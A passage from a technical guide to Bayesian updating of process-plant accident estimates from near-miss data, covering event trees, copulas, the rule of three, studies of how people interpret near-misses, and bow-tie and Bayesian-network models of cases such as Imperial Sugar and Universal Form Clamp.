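The same formula can test the original prior. Gamma(2, 1) implied a 7.5% chance of ten or more excursions in two years, and the operators' prior implied a 12% chance of three or more failures in ten demands. The tank did worse than its designers expected, but not by enough to make the priors seem implausible. If the chance had been one in 10,000, the analyst should have looked for an error in the counts or the prior before relying on an estimate that combines them.

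### Carrying the uncertainty through the tree

Kalantarnia uses only the mean of each distribution in the tree, because each branch of an event tree takes a single value. When the four quantities are independent, the product of their means equals the mean accident rate. This product is also a good approximation to the probability of an accident next year, but it does not show how uncertain the rate is.

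An analyst can find that out by sampling:

1. Draw an excursion rate from Gamma(12, 3).
2. Draw a failure probability for each barrier from its own posterior.
3. Multiply the four numbers to get one possible accident rate.
4. Repeat this, say, 100,000 times and sort the results.

For the tank, the resulting distribution is very wide and has a long upper tail:

| Accidents per 10,000 years | Approximate value |
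|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.15 |
| Median | 3.1 |
| Mean | 6.9 |
| 95th percentile | 25 |

The mean is more than twice the median because a few draws with very high rates pull it up. The true rate has about a 29% chance of exceeding the mean. A manager told only "6.9 in 10,000" would not know that values a hundred times apart were both plausible.

The range matters when a company compares the risk with a limit. If the limit is one accident in 1,000 years, the mean is below it, but the true rate still has about a 20% chance of being above it. Breaking down the uncertainty also shows what to investigate, which a single figure can't do. Most of the tank's uncertainty comes from the relief system, the last barrier. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for 64% of the variance in the accident rate, compared with 24% for the shut-off, 9% for the operators and 3% for the excursion rate. Another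 year of excursion data would therefore narrow the range only slightly. Testing the relief system would narrow it much more, provided that the tests resemble real demands.

Multiplying the means also requires independence. Suppose the tank had two identical relief valves, both of which had to fail before a release, and the analyst estimated one failure probability for both from the same records. The posterior mean is 0.0099, and its square is about 0.98 in 10,000. The correct average of p² over Beta(1, 100) is 1.94 in 10,000, almost twice as high, because an estimate that is too low for one valve is also too low for the other. Nuclear analysts call this a state-of-knowledge correlation, and EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, includes it in its guidance on uncertainty in risk assessments. In the sampling procedure, the analyst can account for it by drawing one value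 and using it for both valves.

### Barriers that fail together

Barriers can also fail together because they share a part, a power supply or a maintenance crew. Consider an alarm and a shut-off that each fail on 10% of occasions. Multiplying the two figures gives a 1% chance that both fail. Now suppose that they share a level sensor, which is faulty on 4% of occasions and disables both. On the remaining 96%, each fails independently with a probability of 6.25%, so each still fails 10% of the time overall. The chance that both fail is

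0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625 × 0.0625 = 0.044

When the alarm has failed, the shut-off has a 44% chance of failing too. Assuming independence would put that chance at 10%, and so understate the probability that both fail by a factor of more than four.

In principle, an event tree can account for weaknesses that barriers share, because the probability at its second barrier is the probability of failure *given that the first has failed*. The plant's records provide this figure. The tank's shut-off was needed only after the operators had failed, so its one failure in three demands reflects any weakness that the two barriers share. Multiplying the probabilities is valid when they all come from such records.

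Priors based on generic tables or routine tests are a problem because they usually describe a barrier when nothing else has failed. The resulting error is likely to persist for the later barriers, which face few demands that could correct it. If the shared component is known, the clearest solution is to give it its own branch in the tree. Otherwise, the analyst needs a prior that allows for dependence between barriers.

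### Linking barriers with a copula

A copula separates what an analyst believes about each quantity from how the quantities move together. Ruppert (2011), in *Statistics and Data Analysis for Financial Engineering*, defines it through percentiles. Take two failure probabilities, p₁ and p₂, with cumulative distribution functions F₁ and F₂. Each function converts a value into its percentile, so u₁ = F₁(p₁) and u₂ = F₂(p₂) both lie between 0 and 1. The copula C is the joint distribution of these percentiles, and the joint distribution of the original quantities is

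P(p₁ ≤ x and p₂ ≤ y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

To sample from the joint distribution, the analyst draws a pair of percentiles from the copula and looks up the failure probability at each barrier's percentile in that barrier's distribution. The prior for the operators could stay Beta(1, 9) and the prior for the shut-off Beta(1, 19), whichever copula linked them. If the barriers are independent, C(u₁, u₂) = u₁ × u₂. If they are perfectly linked, the two percentiles are always equal, so when the operators' failure probability is at the high end of its range, the shut-off's is too.

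The strength of the link between the barriers' priors can have a large effect on the estimated accident rate. With independent priors, the tank's design estimate is one accident in 10,000 years. If the same priors are perfectly linked across the three barriers, the mean rises to 5.1 accidents in 10,000 years, even though the estimate for each barrier is unchanged. The mean rises because when one barrier's failure probability is high, the others' are too.

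In *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis*, Yi and Bier used copulas to link a system's failure probabilities in normal and accident conditions, because the components and their basic reliability are the same in both. They demonstrated the method on hypothetical precursor data, which showed that the calculation works but could not measure how strongly these probabilities are correlated at a real plant.

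Suppose a hypothetical relief system's probability of failure has a prior of Beta(1, 99) in routine tests and Beta(1, 19) in real emergencies, and the system passes 200 tests. The estimate for tests falls from 1% to 0.33%. If the two probabilities are independent, the estimate for emergencies stays at 5%. If they are perfectly linked, it falls to 1.7%. A copula with a moderate correlation gives a result in between, so test data can inform the emergency estimate without being treated as data from real emergencies.

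Seider's group took the idea to the refinery. Pariyani and colleagues linked the barriers of the catalytic cracker described earlier, and they give two reasons to expect dependence between them. Process variables affect one another in nonlinear ways, and the behaviour of human operators affects several barriers. They tried two copulas. The multivariate normal copula generates correlated normal variables and converts them into percentiles. The Cuadras–Augé copula, for two barriers, is

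C(u₁, u₂) = min(u₁, u₂)^θ × (u₁ × u₂)^(1−θ)

where θ runs from 0 for independence to 1 for a perfect link. At values in between, it sometimes gives both barriers exactly the same percentile. With θ at one half, this happens in a third of draws.

Once a copula links the priors, the beta update no longer works for each barrier separately, and the posterior generally has no simple formula. Pariyani and colleagues used random-walk Metropolis–Hastings, a simulation method that starts with trial parameter values and repeatedly proposes small random changes. If a change increases the product of prior and likelihood, the program accepts it. If not, the program accepts it with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one, and otherwise keeps the current values. Over many repetitions, the values it visits form a sample from the posterior. Their version changes the parameters in blocks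 rather than all at once.

They found copulas most useful for rare events, such as failures of the override controller and of the automatic and manual shutdowns, because barriers with plenty of data could inform the estimates for barriers with little. But those estimates are only as reliable as the assumed link between the barriers. If the tank's operators and relief system were perfectly linked, the operators' three failures in ten demands would alone raise the estimate for the relief system from 1% to about 2%. That might be reasonable if both records reflected poor management of the site, but it would make little sense if the operators were new and the relief system was a simple mechanical device in good condition.

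A plant can learn how the failures of two late barriers are related only from events that challenge both, and it lacks data on such events. Moskowitz therefore warns that the records may be too sparse for copulas to reduce the uncertainty enough, and uses simulation instead. An analyst who cannot justify a single strength of dependence can repeat the calculation with several and report the range, which for the tank's design estimate is 1 to 5.1 accidents in 10,000 years.

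## Working out whether a near-miss raises or lowers the accident estimate

The tank's ten near-misses raised its estimated accident rate nearly sevenfold, but near-misses do not always raise the estimate. Each one shows both that dangerous events happen and that a barrier worked. According to the American Industrial Hygiene Association (AIHA), some people mistakenly think a run of near-misses means an accident is due, while others mistakenly think the run is bound to continue. In a Bayesian update, whether the estimate rises or falls depends on how far the event progressed toward an accident and how much the analyst already knew.

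### One barrier that always holds

Suppose that n initiating events occur in T years and a single barrier stops them all. With the gamma and beta priors introduced earlier, the estimated accident rate is

(a + n)/(b + T) × α/(α + β + n)

As n increases, the first factor, the event rate, rises and the second, the barrier's failure probability, falls. With T fixed, one more stopped event multiplies the event rate by (a + n + 1)/(a + n) and the failure probability by (α + β + n)/(α + β + n + 1). The product of these two ratios is greater than 1 if α + β > a, less than 1 if α + β < a, and equal to 1 if α + β = a.

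A near-miss changes the less certain of the two priors more, because one more observation makes a bigger proportional difference to the prior with less weight. If an analyst knows the barrier well but has little idea how often excursions occur, a stopped excursion is mainly evidence that excursions are more frequent than expected, so the accident estimate rises. If the barrier is new and the excursion rate is familiar, the same event is mainly evidence that the barrier works, so the estimate falls.

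If both priors come from the same complete records, the two weights, a and α + β, are equal, because every event in those records was also a demand on the barrier. The formula then reduces to α/(b + T), the number of barrier failures divided by the time, so the events that the barrier stopped have no effect. For the same reason, leaving the operators' successes out of the tank's records did not change its accident rate.

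For the tank, a is 2 and α + β for the operators is 10, so the estimate rises each time they stop an excursion. In the next table, the shut-off and the relief system stay at their prior means.

| Excursions in two years, all stopped by the operators | Excursions per year | Operator failure | Accidents per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 10% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 7.1% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 5.0% | 1.0 |
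| 20 | 7.3 | 3.3% | 1.2 |

Ten stopped excursions in two years double the estimated event rate and halve the operators' estimated failure probability, so the accident estimate stays at its design value of 1 in 10,000 years. With no excursions in those two years, the estimate would have fallen to a third of that value. Ten near-misses are therefore bad news compared with none, even though they leave the estimate unchanged. The prior implied four excursions over the same period, and if the operators had stopped exactly four, the estimate would have fallen by more than a quarter.

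With a weaker prior for the operators, near-misses lower the accident estimate instead of raising it. Beta(0.1, 0.9) has the same mean of 10% but counts as only one demand. With this prior, the estimate is 0.18 accidents in 10,000 years after ten stopped excursions, compared with 0.33 after none.

The derivation assumes that the frequency of excursions is unrelated to the quality of the barrier. If tired operators both cause excursions and miss alarms, each excursion is also evidence that the operators may miss alarms, so the accident estimate after a stopped excursion should be higher than the formula gives.

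### Near-misses that get past several barriers

The estimate rises much more when barriers fail along the way. Suppose the tank had only one excursion in two years:

| What happened | Accidents per 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| No excursion | 0.33 |
| The operators stopped it | 0.45 |
| The operators failed and the shut-off stopped it | 0.87 |
| Both failed and the relief system worked | 1.7 |

Each time a barrier fails, its estimated failure probability rises, and only the barrier that finally held looks more reliable afterwards. If the operators had stopped all ten of the tank's excursions, the accident estimate would have stayed at its design value, so the entire rise comes from the three they did not stop.

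An event that gets past one barrier can still lower the accident estimate if the next barrier stops it and was almost untested before. Suppose the analyst knows the excursion rate and the operators' failure probability almost exactly, but the shut-off is a new design whose failure probability has a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. A single success cuts the shut-off's estimated failure probability from 50% to 25%, which halves the accident estimate.

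### The rule of three

Analysts often want an upper limit on the failure probability of a barrier that has never failed. If the barrier fails with probability p on each demand, the chance of no failures in n demands is (1 − p)ⁿ. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*.

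Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen, provided n is above 30. For 100 demands, the limit is about 3%. For ten, the rule gives 30%, but the exact limit is 26%. A two-sided interval like the one the University of York describes leaves 2.5% in the upper tail instead of 5%, which raises the limit to about 3.7/n. The rule also works for time, with T years in place of n demands.

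The limit shows how little a short clean record rules out, but it is a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% limits chosen out of caution can backfire in later calculations, and concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative." In the tank example, the operators' upper limit after ten successes in ten demands is 26%, well above the design estimate of 10%. An analyst who put 26% into the event tree would get 5.2 accidents in 10,000 years instead of 1.0, and a perfect record would appear to increase the risk.

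*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that using a limit for every barrier compounds the pessimism. If two barriers each have an independent 5% chance of being worse than their limits, the chance that both are worse is only 0.25%.

### Many near-misses and no catastrophe

The same question comes up for catastrophes that have never happened. Vasco Grilo (2024) argues in *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely* that the more high-risk years have ended in a near-miss, the less likely the next one is to end in catastrophe. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in such a year is either 50% or 5%. A run of twenty near-miss years has a probability of about one in a million in the first case and 36% in the second, so it is about 375,000 times more likely if the chance is 5%.

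This argument concerns the *conditional* probability, the chance of a catastrophe given that the year is a high-risk one. The *unconditional* probability is the chance of a catastrophe next year when nobody yet knows whether the year will be high-risk. It equals the probability of a high-risk year multiplied by the conditional probability, and Grilo finds that it tends to rise with the number of near-misses. If N of the past T years were near-miss years, the formula is

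(1 + N)/(1/r + T) × 1/(1/c + N)

Here r is the prior probability that a year is high-risk, and c is the prior probability that a high-risk year is catastrophic. With both at one half and T at 20, the results are:

| Near-miss years in 20 | Next year is high-risk | Catastrophe if it is | Catastrophe next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 50% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 27% | 14% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 50% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
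| 20 | 95% | 4.5% | 4.3% |

The fall in the conditional probability is more general than the rise in the unconditional probability, because only the rise depends on the prior for high-risk years. Grilo's formula is the one-barrier formula with a and α both equal to 1, so α + β equals 1/c. This is always greater than 1, so these priors guarantee a rise. If the prior for high-risk years counted as five events and the prior for catastrophe as two demands, each near-miss would lower the unconditional probability too.

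Grilo also argues that a long run of near-misses without a catastrophe is a reason to doubt that they were really near. This is reasonable if the events were called near-misses because of a general impression of danger. The argument is weaker if there are records of which barriers failed, because later good luck does not change how far an earlier event progressed toward an accident.

Some writers have used near-misses to argue that the risk is high. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* assumes that at least one near-miss in 100 becomes a catastrophe and counts about one near-miss a year, which implies a risk of around 1% a year. Fixing the ratio in advance amounts to giving the barrier a prior of unlimited weight, so more frequent near-misses can only raise the estimate. However, the available record could hardly refute the assumed ratio. If the ratio were 1 in 100, there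 would be a 61% chance that fifty near-misses would pass without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, such a record rules out only ratios above about 6%.

Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* examines cases of near nuclear use from the Cold War onwards and concludes that inadvertent use is more probable than most people had thought. This need not conflict with Grilo's argument. Learning of more near-misses over the same number of years can raise the estimated probability of an accident while lowering the estimated probability that any one near-miss becomes an accident. CRASSH, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, accepts that any one nuclear incident is unlikely to escalate, because cool heads tend to prevail, but argues that there have been so many incidents that even a low probability is too high for comfort.

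A further objection is that people can study past near-misses only if they survived them. If a catastrophe would have left nobody to examine the record, every surviving observer would see a record without one, whether the chance of catastrophe had been 50% or 5%, so it is unclear how much that record shows. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* discusses this kind of selection but argues that the absence of nuclear war is not evidence of such selection, because near-misses typically outnumber accidents by hundreds to one. The problem is much smaller for chemical plants, since an explosion at one plant leaves plenty of people to record it.

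### How people interpret near-misses

Managers who hear about a near-miss rarely do any of these calculations. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure, or a near-miss in which luck had prevented a failure. Participants rated the manager similarly after a near-miss and a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

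Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near-misses affect people's own choices. In one experiment, they gave two groups the same failure data and gave only one group an extra paragraph about near-misses. Across the studies, people with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often. The analysis suggested that they felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure was less likely, which counts against the explanation that they were sensibly updating its probability. Expertise may not prevent this effect. A later study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions after near-misses involving floods or hurricanes, according to Newswise.

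Bogani, Faccenda and colleagues (2023) replicated the effect on perceived risk with a real event in *The near-miss effect in flood risk estimation*. In autumn 2018, a severe storm caused floods across northern Italy, but the Seveso, a river that often floods parts of Milan, did not overflow. The researchers randomly assigned 241 people, 151 of them from flood-prone areas, to read one of two texts about the river. One text added that the river had stayed within its banks during the storm and included a picture of the dry riverbed. The other included a map instead. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average flood risk rating was 3.92 in the near-miss group and 4.47 in the control group, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Living in a flood-prone area did not significantly change the effect.

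The lower rating may be reasonable. One of the two questions behind it asked whether the river was likely to overflow the next time heavy rain fell, and a storm without a flood is some evidence that this conditional probability is lower. But it should be weak evidence, because Milan had 104 floods between 1976 and 2016. The study can't show whether people lowered their estimates too much.

The evidence about behaviour is weaker. The two groups did not differ significantly in their intentions to protect their homes or buy insurance. Bogani and colleagues found only an indirect effect, in a statistical model where lower perceived risk reduced the damage people expected, which reduced their intentions. In their simulation of a neighbourhood of 1,615 households, expected flood losses were about 6% higher after a near-miss. But the simulation compared near-miss participants from flood-prone areas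 with control participants from safe ones, so it did not isolate the effect of the near-miss.

Other studies have mixed results. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) found that near-losses affected supply and demand in an experimental insurance market but not individuals' evaluations. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter* surveyed agricultural students in Ireland and found that the 106 who had had a close call in the past year tended to see farm work as more dangerous. The survey was not an experiment, so the link could also exist because students with close calls do more dangerous work.

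How people interpret a near-miss may explain some of the variation. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur. An article in Crisis Response Journal reports that people are more likely to take precautions when the description stresses how close the event came to causing harm. The wording of a near-miss report could therefore matter. "The shut-off prevented an overflow" and "the operators missed the alarm, leaving two barriers" can describe the same excursion and add the same counts to the event tree, but the second is more likely to prompt a manager to act.

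## Updating a bow-tie diagram or a Bayesian network

An event tree starts from an initiating event and leaves out its causes. The tank's ten excursions counted the same whether a pump had jammed or somebody had set the wrong flow. A *bow-tie* diagram includes the causes. The critical event, or *top event*, such as a release of vapour, is at the centre. On the right, an event tree branches through the barriers to the end states. On the left, a *fault tree* traces the top event back to basic failures, which it combines with gates. The output event of an AND gate occurs only if all the failures below it occur, so if they are independent, their probabilities multiply. An OR gate needs only one failure, so the probability of its output event is one minus the probability that none of the failures occurs.

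*Dynamic risk analysis using bow-tie approach* (Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte, 2012) kept this diagram and updated its two sides separately. Their 2013 paper, *Dynamic safety analysis of process systems by mapping bow-tie into Bayesian network*, converted the diagram into a Bayesian network. Khakzad Rostami's thesis also has a chapter on each method and applies each to an accident.

### Physical measurements for the causes, failure counts for the barriers

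In February 2008, a dust explosion devastated the Imperial Sugar factory in the US state of Georgia. Investigators found that sugar dust had built up inside a recently enclosed conveyor, where an overheated bearing reportedly ignited it. The top event in the thesis's bow-tie is a dangerous concentration of dust. Most of the causes on the left of the diagram have fixed failure rates, but two depend on measurements that the factory could take at any time.

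One of these causes is a blockage on the conveyor, which occurs when sugar flows onto the belt faster than the belt carries it away. If the speed of the sugar follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.5 metres per second, then

P(blockage) = e^(−belt speed / 1.5)

At a belt speed of 2 metres per second, this is 26%. At 4 metres per second, it is 7%.

The other is a clogged dust pipe. Its failure time follows a Weibull distribution, which allows the risk to grow as the pipe ages:

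P(clogged within t years) = 1 − e^(−(t/θ)^1.5), where θ = e^(0.01 + 0.2V + 6.75d)

Here V is the air velocity in metres per second and d is the pipe's diameter in metres. With V at 2 and d at 0.1, θ is 2.96 and the chance of a clog within a year is 18%. Doubling the air velocity cuts that chance to 10%.

A new reading therefore changes the top event's probability immediately, even if there has been no near-miss. Khakzad Rostami also found that air velocity affected the risk much more than belt speed did, which suggests how to reduce it. But the result depends on how accurate the formulas are. Khakzad Rostami fitted the four constants in the dust pipe's formula to four failure times, which left no data to test the fit.

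On the right are three barriers: an alarm for high dust concentrations, measures to prevent ignition, and vents to stop a first explosion from spreading. Khakzad Rostami gives each barrier a failure rate per year and updates it with the gamma–Poisson formula used earlier for the tank's excursions. The alarm's prior rate is 0.349 failures a year, and the published results imply that this prior counts as about 0.88 failures in 2.53 years. After seven failures in four years, the posterior mean is

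(0.88 + 7) / (2.53 + 4) = 1.21 failures a year

Khakzad Rostami calculates a failure probability for the event tree as 1 − e^(−rate × time). The alarm's probability of failing within one year rises from 29% to 70%. The seven failures were invented to demonstrate the method, so these figures are not evidence about the alarms at Imperial Sugar.

The update uses only the number of times the alarm failed and the time elapsed, so it ignores how often the alarm worked. Seven failures in those four years would give a rate of 1.21 whether the alarm had faced eight demands and worked once, or had faced 700 and worked 99% of the time. Similarly, four years without a failure would lower the rate to 0.13 whether the alarm had worked fifty times or had never been needed.

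This also distorts the accident estimate. If dangerous dust concentrations become twice as common, the same alarm will fail about twice as often per year. The bow-tie then multiplies a higher top-event probability by a higher alarm failure probability, even though the alarm is no less reliable than before.

A yearly failure rate suits a device better if it can break unnoticed and stay broken until somebody tests it. The chance that such a device is broken when needed is roughly its failure rate times half the interval between tests. An alarm that breaks 0.349 times a year and is tested monthly would be broken about 1.5% of the time. To estimate the failure rate, the analyst should count faults found in tests as well as failures in emergencies. If the data consist of demands, as they do for the tank, the beta update is better because it also counts successes.

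### Turning a bow-tie into a network

A bow-tie has a further limitation when a cause of the top event also disables a barrier, as the stuck gauge did at Buncefield. Suppose that 5% of fills at a depot lead to an excursion. In 2% of fills, a stuck gauge causes the excursion and also silences the alarm. In the other 3%, a faulty controller causes it, and the alarm fails only 1% of the time. The alarm therefore fails in 41% of all excursions. A bow-tie with this figure correctly estimates that 2% of fills lead to an excursion without an alarm.

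If the depot installs a gauge that never sticks, the analyst reduces the excursion probability on the left of the bow-tie to 3%, but the alarm's failure probability on the right stays at 41%. The new estimate is 1.2% of fills, forty times the true figure of 0.03%. The error arises because a bow-tie cannot automatically revise the 41% when the mix of causes changes. Khakzad Rostami argues that a bow-tie cannot make a barrier's failure depend on the top event at all, which is a little too strong, since the 41% did take the top event into account.

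A Bayesian network can represent a cause shared by two events. It has a node for each variable and arrows from each variable to those that directly depend on it. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of its *parents*, the nodes with arrows pointing to it. The gauge is one node with arrows to both the excursion and the alarm, so changing its probability updates the probabilities of both.

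Khakzad Rostami's rules for converting a bow-tie are:

1. Turn each basic failure in the fault tree into a node with its prior probability.
2. Turn each gate into a node whose table contains only zeros and ones. For an AND gate, the probability of failure is 1 if all the parents have failed and 0 otherwise.
3. Turn each barrier into a node that either works or fails. Draw an arrow to it from an earlier barrier only if that barrier's success or failure changes its failure probability.
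4. Draw an arrow from the top event to a barrier under the same condition. A petrol release can generate static electricity, for example, which makes ignition more likely.
5. Add one node that lists all the end states, including a "safe" state for when the top event does not occur.

These rules reproduce the bow-tie, and the analyst can then add shared causes. Nodes can also have more than two states. In a separate example, Khakzad Rostami models an alarm that can stay silent when needed, sound falsely or sound correctly. The operator never acts if the alarm stays silent, and fails to act after 7% of false alarms and 1% of correct ones.

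### Diagnosing one accident

The thesis applies these rules to an accident at Universal Form Clamp in Bellwood, Illinois. On 14 June 2006, a flammable vapour cloud spilled from a heated mixing tank and ignited, killing one person and injuring two. The temperature controls had malfunctioned, and a broken fan belt had stopped the ventilation.

In the fault tree, vapour overflows only if the automatic temperature control, the manual temperature control and the ventilation all fail. Each has several possible causes joined by OR gates. Their failure probabilities come to 25.5%, 8.9% and 7.5%, which multiply to 0.00168. The worst end state is a fire with heavy damage and many deaths. It also requires the vapour to ignite, the sprinklers to fail and the fire alarm to fail:

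0.00168 × 0.2 × 0.04 × 0.0013 = 1.75 in 100 million

The bow-tie and the network give the same result.

Analysts can also use the network to work backwards from an accident to its causes, which Khakzad Rostami calls *probability updating*. The analyst enters one observed end state, and the software uses Bayes' theorem to revise the probability of every other node. Suppose the end state is a fire with moderate damage and few deaths. The overflow must have occurred, so the automatic temperature control must have failed. The pneumatic unit in that control had a prior failure probability of 20.15%, and its posterior is 0.2015/0.2546, or 79%. By the same reasoning, the fan belt's failure probability rises from 5% to 67%. The most probable full explanation, at 24%, is that the pneumatic unit, the operator's thermometer and the fan belt all failed.

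This result would help an investigator decide what to inspect first. It resembles what the real investigators found, but that does not confirm the model, because Khakzad Rostami built the model from their report. This kind of updating also does not change the network's tables, so an investigator of the next accident would start from the same priors.

### Learning from repeated events

*Probability adapting* permanently revises the priors in the network's tables, using the number of times each end state has occurred. It is the network's equivalent of the updates on the tank. Khakzad Rostami used a program called HUGIN, and *aHUGIN* (Olesen, Lauritzen and Jensen, 2013) explains how an adaptive version of it works.

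Their program treats each row of a probability table as a set of imaginary past cases. When the analyst enters a new case that fits that row, the program adds one to the count for the observed state. For a node with two states, this is the beta update from the tank example. The program can also slightly reduce the weight of earlier cases each time a new one is entered, so the estimates can follow a plant that changes.

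Adapting becomes less reliable when cases leave some variables unobserved, because the program has to infer the missing states from the current probabilities. Olesen and colleagues tested the program in 36 experiments, each with 10,000 simulated cases from a small medical network. With complete data, it reached the correct probabilities quickly, and the influence of the priors disappeared after a few hundred cases. With only four variables observed, it correctly learned how often smokers were short of breath, but it slightly overestimated how many smokers had bronchitis and underestimated how often bronchitis caused breathlessness.

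A record of end states at a plant has the same weakness. It may show that vapour overflowed seven times without showing whether a broken belt or a blocked duct stopped the ventilation. The network will still give each cause a new probability, but the relative probabilities of the two causes will depend mostly on the priors.

### Why the worst outcome became 10,000 times more likely

Khakzad Rostami adapted the Universal Form Clamp network to four years of invented records. By the end of the second year, there had been four overflows without a fire and one fire in which both the sprinklers and the alarm worked. In the fourth year, there was another overflow without a fire, and a fire in which the alarm failed. The worst outcome never occurred, but its estimated probability rose by four orders of magnitude, from 1.75 in 100 million to roughly 1 in 6,000. Khakzad Rostami concluded that without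 better safety measures, the worst outcome could be expected in the near future.

More frequent overflows can explain only part of the increase. The prior probability of an overflow was 0.00168, so it could have grown at most 595-fold before reaching 1. The rest of the increase must have come from the barriers.

It is also unclear whether the evidence included periods when nothing happened. The network has a "safe" state for such periods, but the thesis describes the evidence only as counts of harmful or potentially harmful end states. After the second year, for example, it consists of the four overflows and the fire. If those are the only cases entered, vapour overflows in every one of them, and the updated network would give overflows a high probability however many quiet days had passed between them.

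A simplified reconstruction shows how much this matters. It uses the seven events just described and treats the overflow as a single node. Khakzad Rostami gives no prior weights for the adaptation, so each prior here counts as ten cases, the default in Olesen and colleagues' program for a node with two states. The last column adds the quiet days and treats each day as a case, because a year with several events cannot be a single case.

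| Quantity | Prior | Seven events only | Seven events in 1,461 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vapour overflows | 0.0017 | 0.41 | 0.0048 |
| Vapour ignites | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sprinklers fail in a fire | 0.04 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Alarm fails in a fire | 0.0013 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Worst outcome | 1.75 in 100 million | 2.7 in 10,000 | 3.2 in a million |
| Increase | | 16,000-fold | 180-fold |

With the seven events alone, the increase is about four orders of magnitude, as in the thesis. Revising the ten basic causes separately, as the full network does, would reduce it to roughly 3,000-fold. The reconstruction does not prove that Khakzad Rostami left out the quiet periods, but leaving them out could produce an increase of about the reported size.

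Even with the quiet days included, the worst outcome becomes 180 times more likely, mainly because of one alarm failure. The prior probability of alarm failure was 0.13%, but that estimate had the weight of only ten fires, so one failure in two fires raised it 65-fold. If the prior had had the weight of 1,000 fires, the same failure would have less than doubled the probability, and the worst outcome would have become only about five times more likely.

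The same seven events can thus increase the estimate 16,000-fold or fivefold, depending on the prior weights and what counts as a case. Both choices are easy to overlook, so an analyst who uses probability adapting should state them. The analyst can account for exposure by entering thousands of quiet days, but it is simpler to estimate the yearly overflow rate separately with the gamma–Poisson formula and use the network only for what happens after an overflow.

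### Five weeks of drilling

Khakzad Rostami also applied a network to offshore drilling. The top event is a *kick*, an unwanted flow of fluid from the rock into the well. If the crew does not detect and contain it, the kick can become a *blowout*, an uncontrolled release. Blowouts are rare, but kicks and their causes are more common, so they are well suited as precursor data.

This example has two causes that affect both sides of the bow-tie. The crew uses the same density meter to mix the drilling mud and to check the returning mud for signs of a kick, so a faulty meter can both cause a kick and help hide it. Poor cementing can lead to a kick by making mud losses more likely, and it also weakens the steel casing that has to contain the kick. The blowout probability is 2.55 in a million in a bow-tie that treats these failures as independent and 4.60 in a million in the network.

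Khakzad Rostami then assumed a five-week record of near-misses and smaller incidents, including failures of the pump, its controls and the power supply. The estimated probability of a kick rose more than fourfold and that of a blowout more than sevenfold. The thesis does not explain why the blowout probability rose faster. All the revised nodes were causes of a kick, so with unchanged barriers the probability of a blowout should have risen no faster than that of a kick.

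Unlike the record in the Universal Form Clamp example, this one identifies the parts that failed, so the network does not have to infer them from the end state. But the estimates still depend on how the analyst accounts for the hours when the pump worked.

### Barriers that age

The networks described so far have no built-in way to represent a barrier deteriorating over time. A *dynamic Bayesian network* does this by repeating the network for each period and drawing arrows from one period to the next. *Probabilistic Hazard Analysis Framework with Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses one to model structures exposed to both corrosion and earthquakes. Corrosion in each period depends on corrosion in the previous period. Earthquake damage depends on the previous damage, the current corrosion and the strength of the shaking. Earlier periods have no further effect, which keeps the calculation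 manageable.

For example, suppose a shut-off valve starts in good condition and has a 10% chance each year of becoming worn. It fails on 2% of demands when in good condition and on 20% when worn. After five years, there is a 41% chance that it is worn, so its overall failure probability has risen from 2% to 9.4% without any new observation. If the valve then fails on a demand, the chance that it is worn rises to 87%, and unless somebody repairs it, the probability that it fails on the next demand is 18%. If it had worked instead, the chance that it is worn would have fallen only to 36%.

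Much recent work concerns how to estimate a barrier's condition. In *Accounting for Safety Barriers Degradation in the Risk Assessment*, Di Maio, Scapinello and colleagues (2021) define several "health states" for each barrier, assess its state from performance indicators, and assign a failure probability to each state. *A Physics-of-Failure (PoF) model-based Dynamic Bayesian Network* (2024) instead uses a physical model of ageing to calculate a barrier's failure probability from its age and the strength of an earthquake, and applies the result to a chemical facility.

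Other researchers have concentrated on bringing more kinds of data into the estimate. Yuan, Reniers and Yang (2023), in *Dynamic-risk-informed safety barrier management*, built a simulation tool that can combine routine tests, continuous monitoring and accident precursors. It starts from a bow-tie but does not require a full Bayesian network. For two barriers that share a component, they use a formula for the probability that the second fails once the first has failed:

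r + (c / p₁) × (1 − r), where r = (p₂ − c) / (1 − c)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two barriers' overall failure probabilities, c is the failure probability of the shared component, and r is that of the second barrier's remaining parts. The alarm and shut-off discussed earlier each failed 10% of the time and shared a sensor that failed 4% of the time. For them, the formula gives 44%, the same as the direct calculation. If the only problem is one shared component, this formula can correct an ordinary event tree.

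Stanley, an engineer at Shell, describes updating a bow-tie with live maintenance records of planned work and repairs. These records could fill some of the gaps left by near-misses, because a technician who finds a seized valve provides evidence about a barrier that may not have been needed for years. Chati and colleagues built a dynamic network for a furnace at a gas treatment unit in Hassi R'mel, Algeria. It covers several operating states of the equipment and takes in precursor data continuously.

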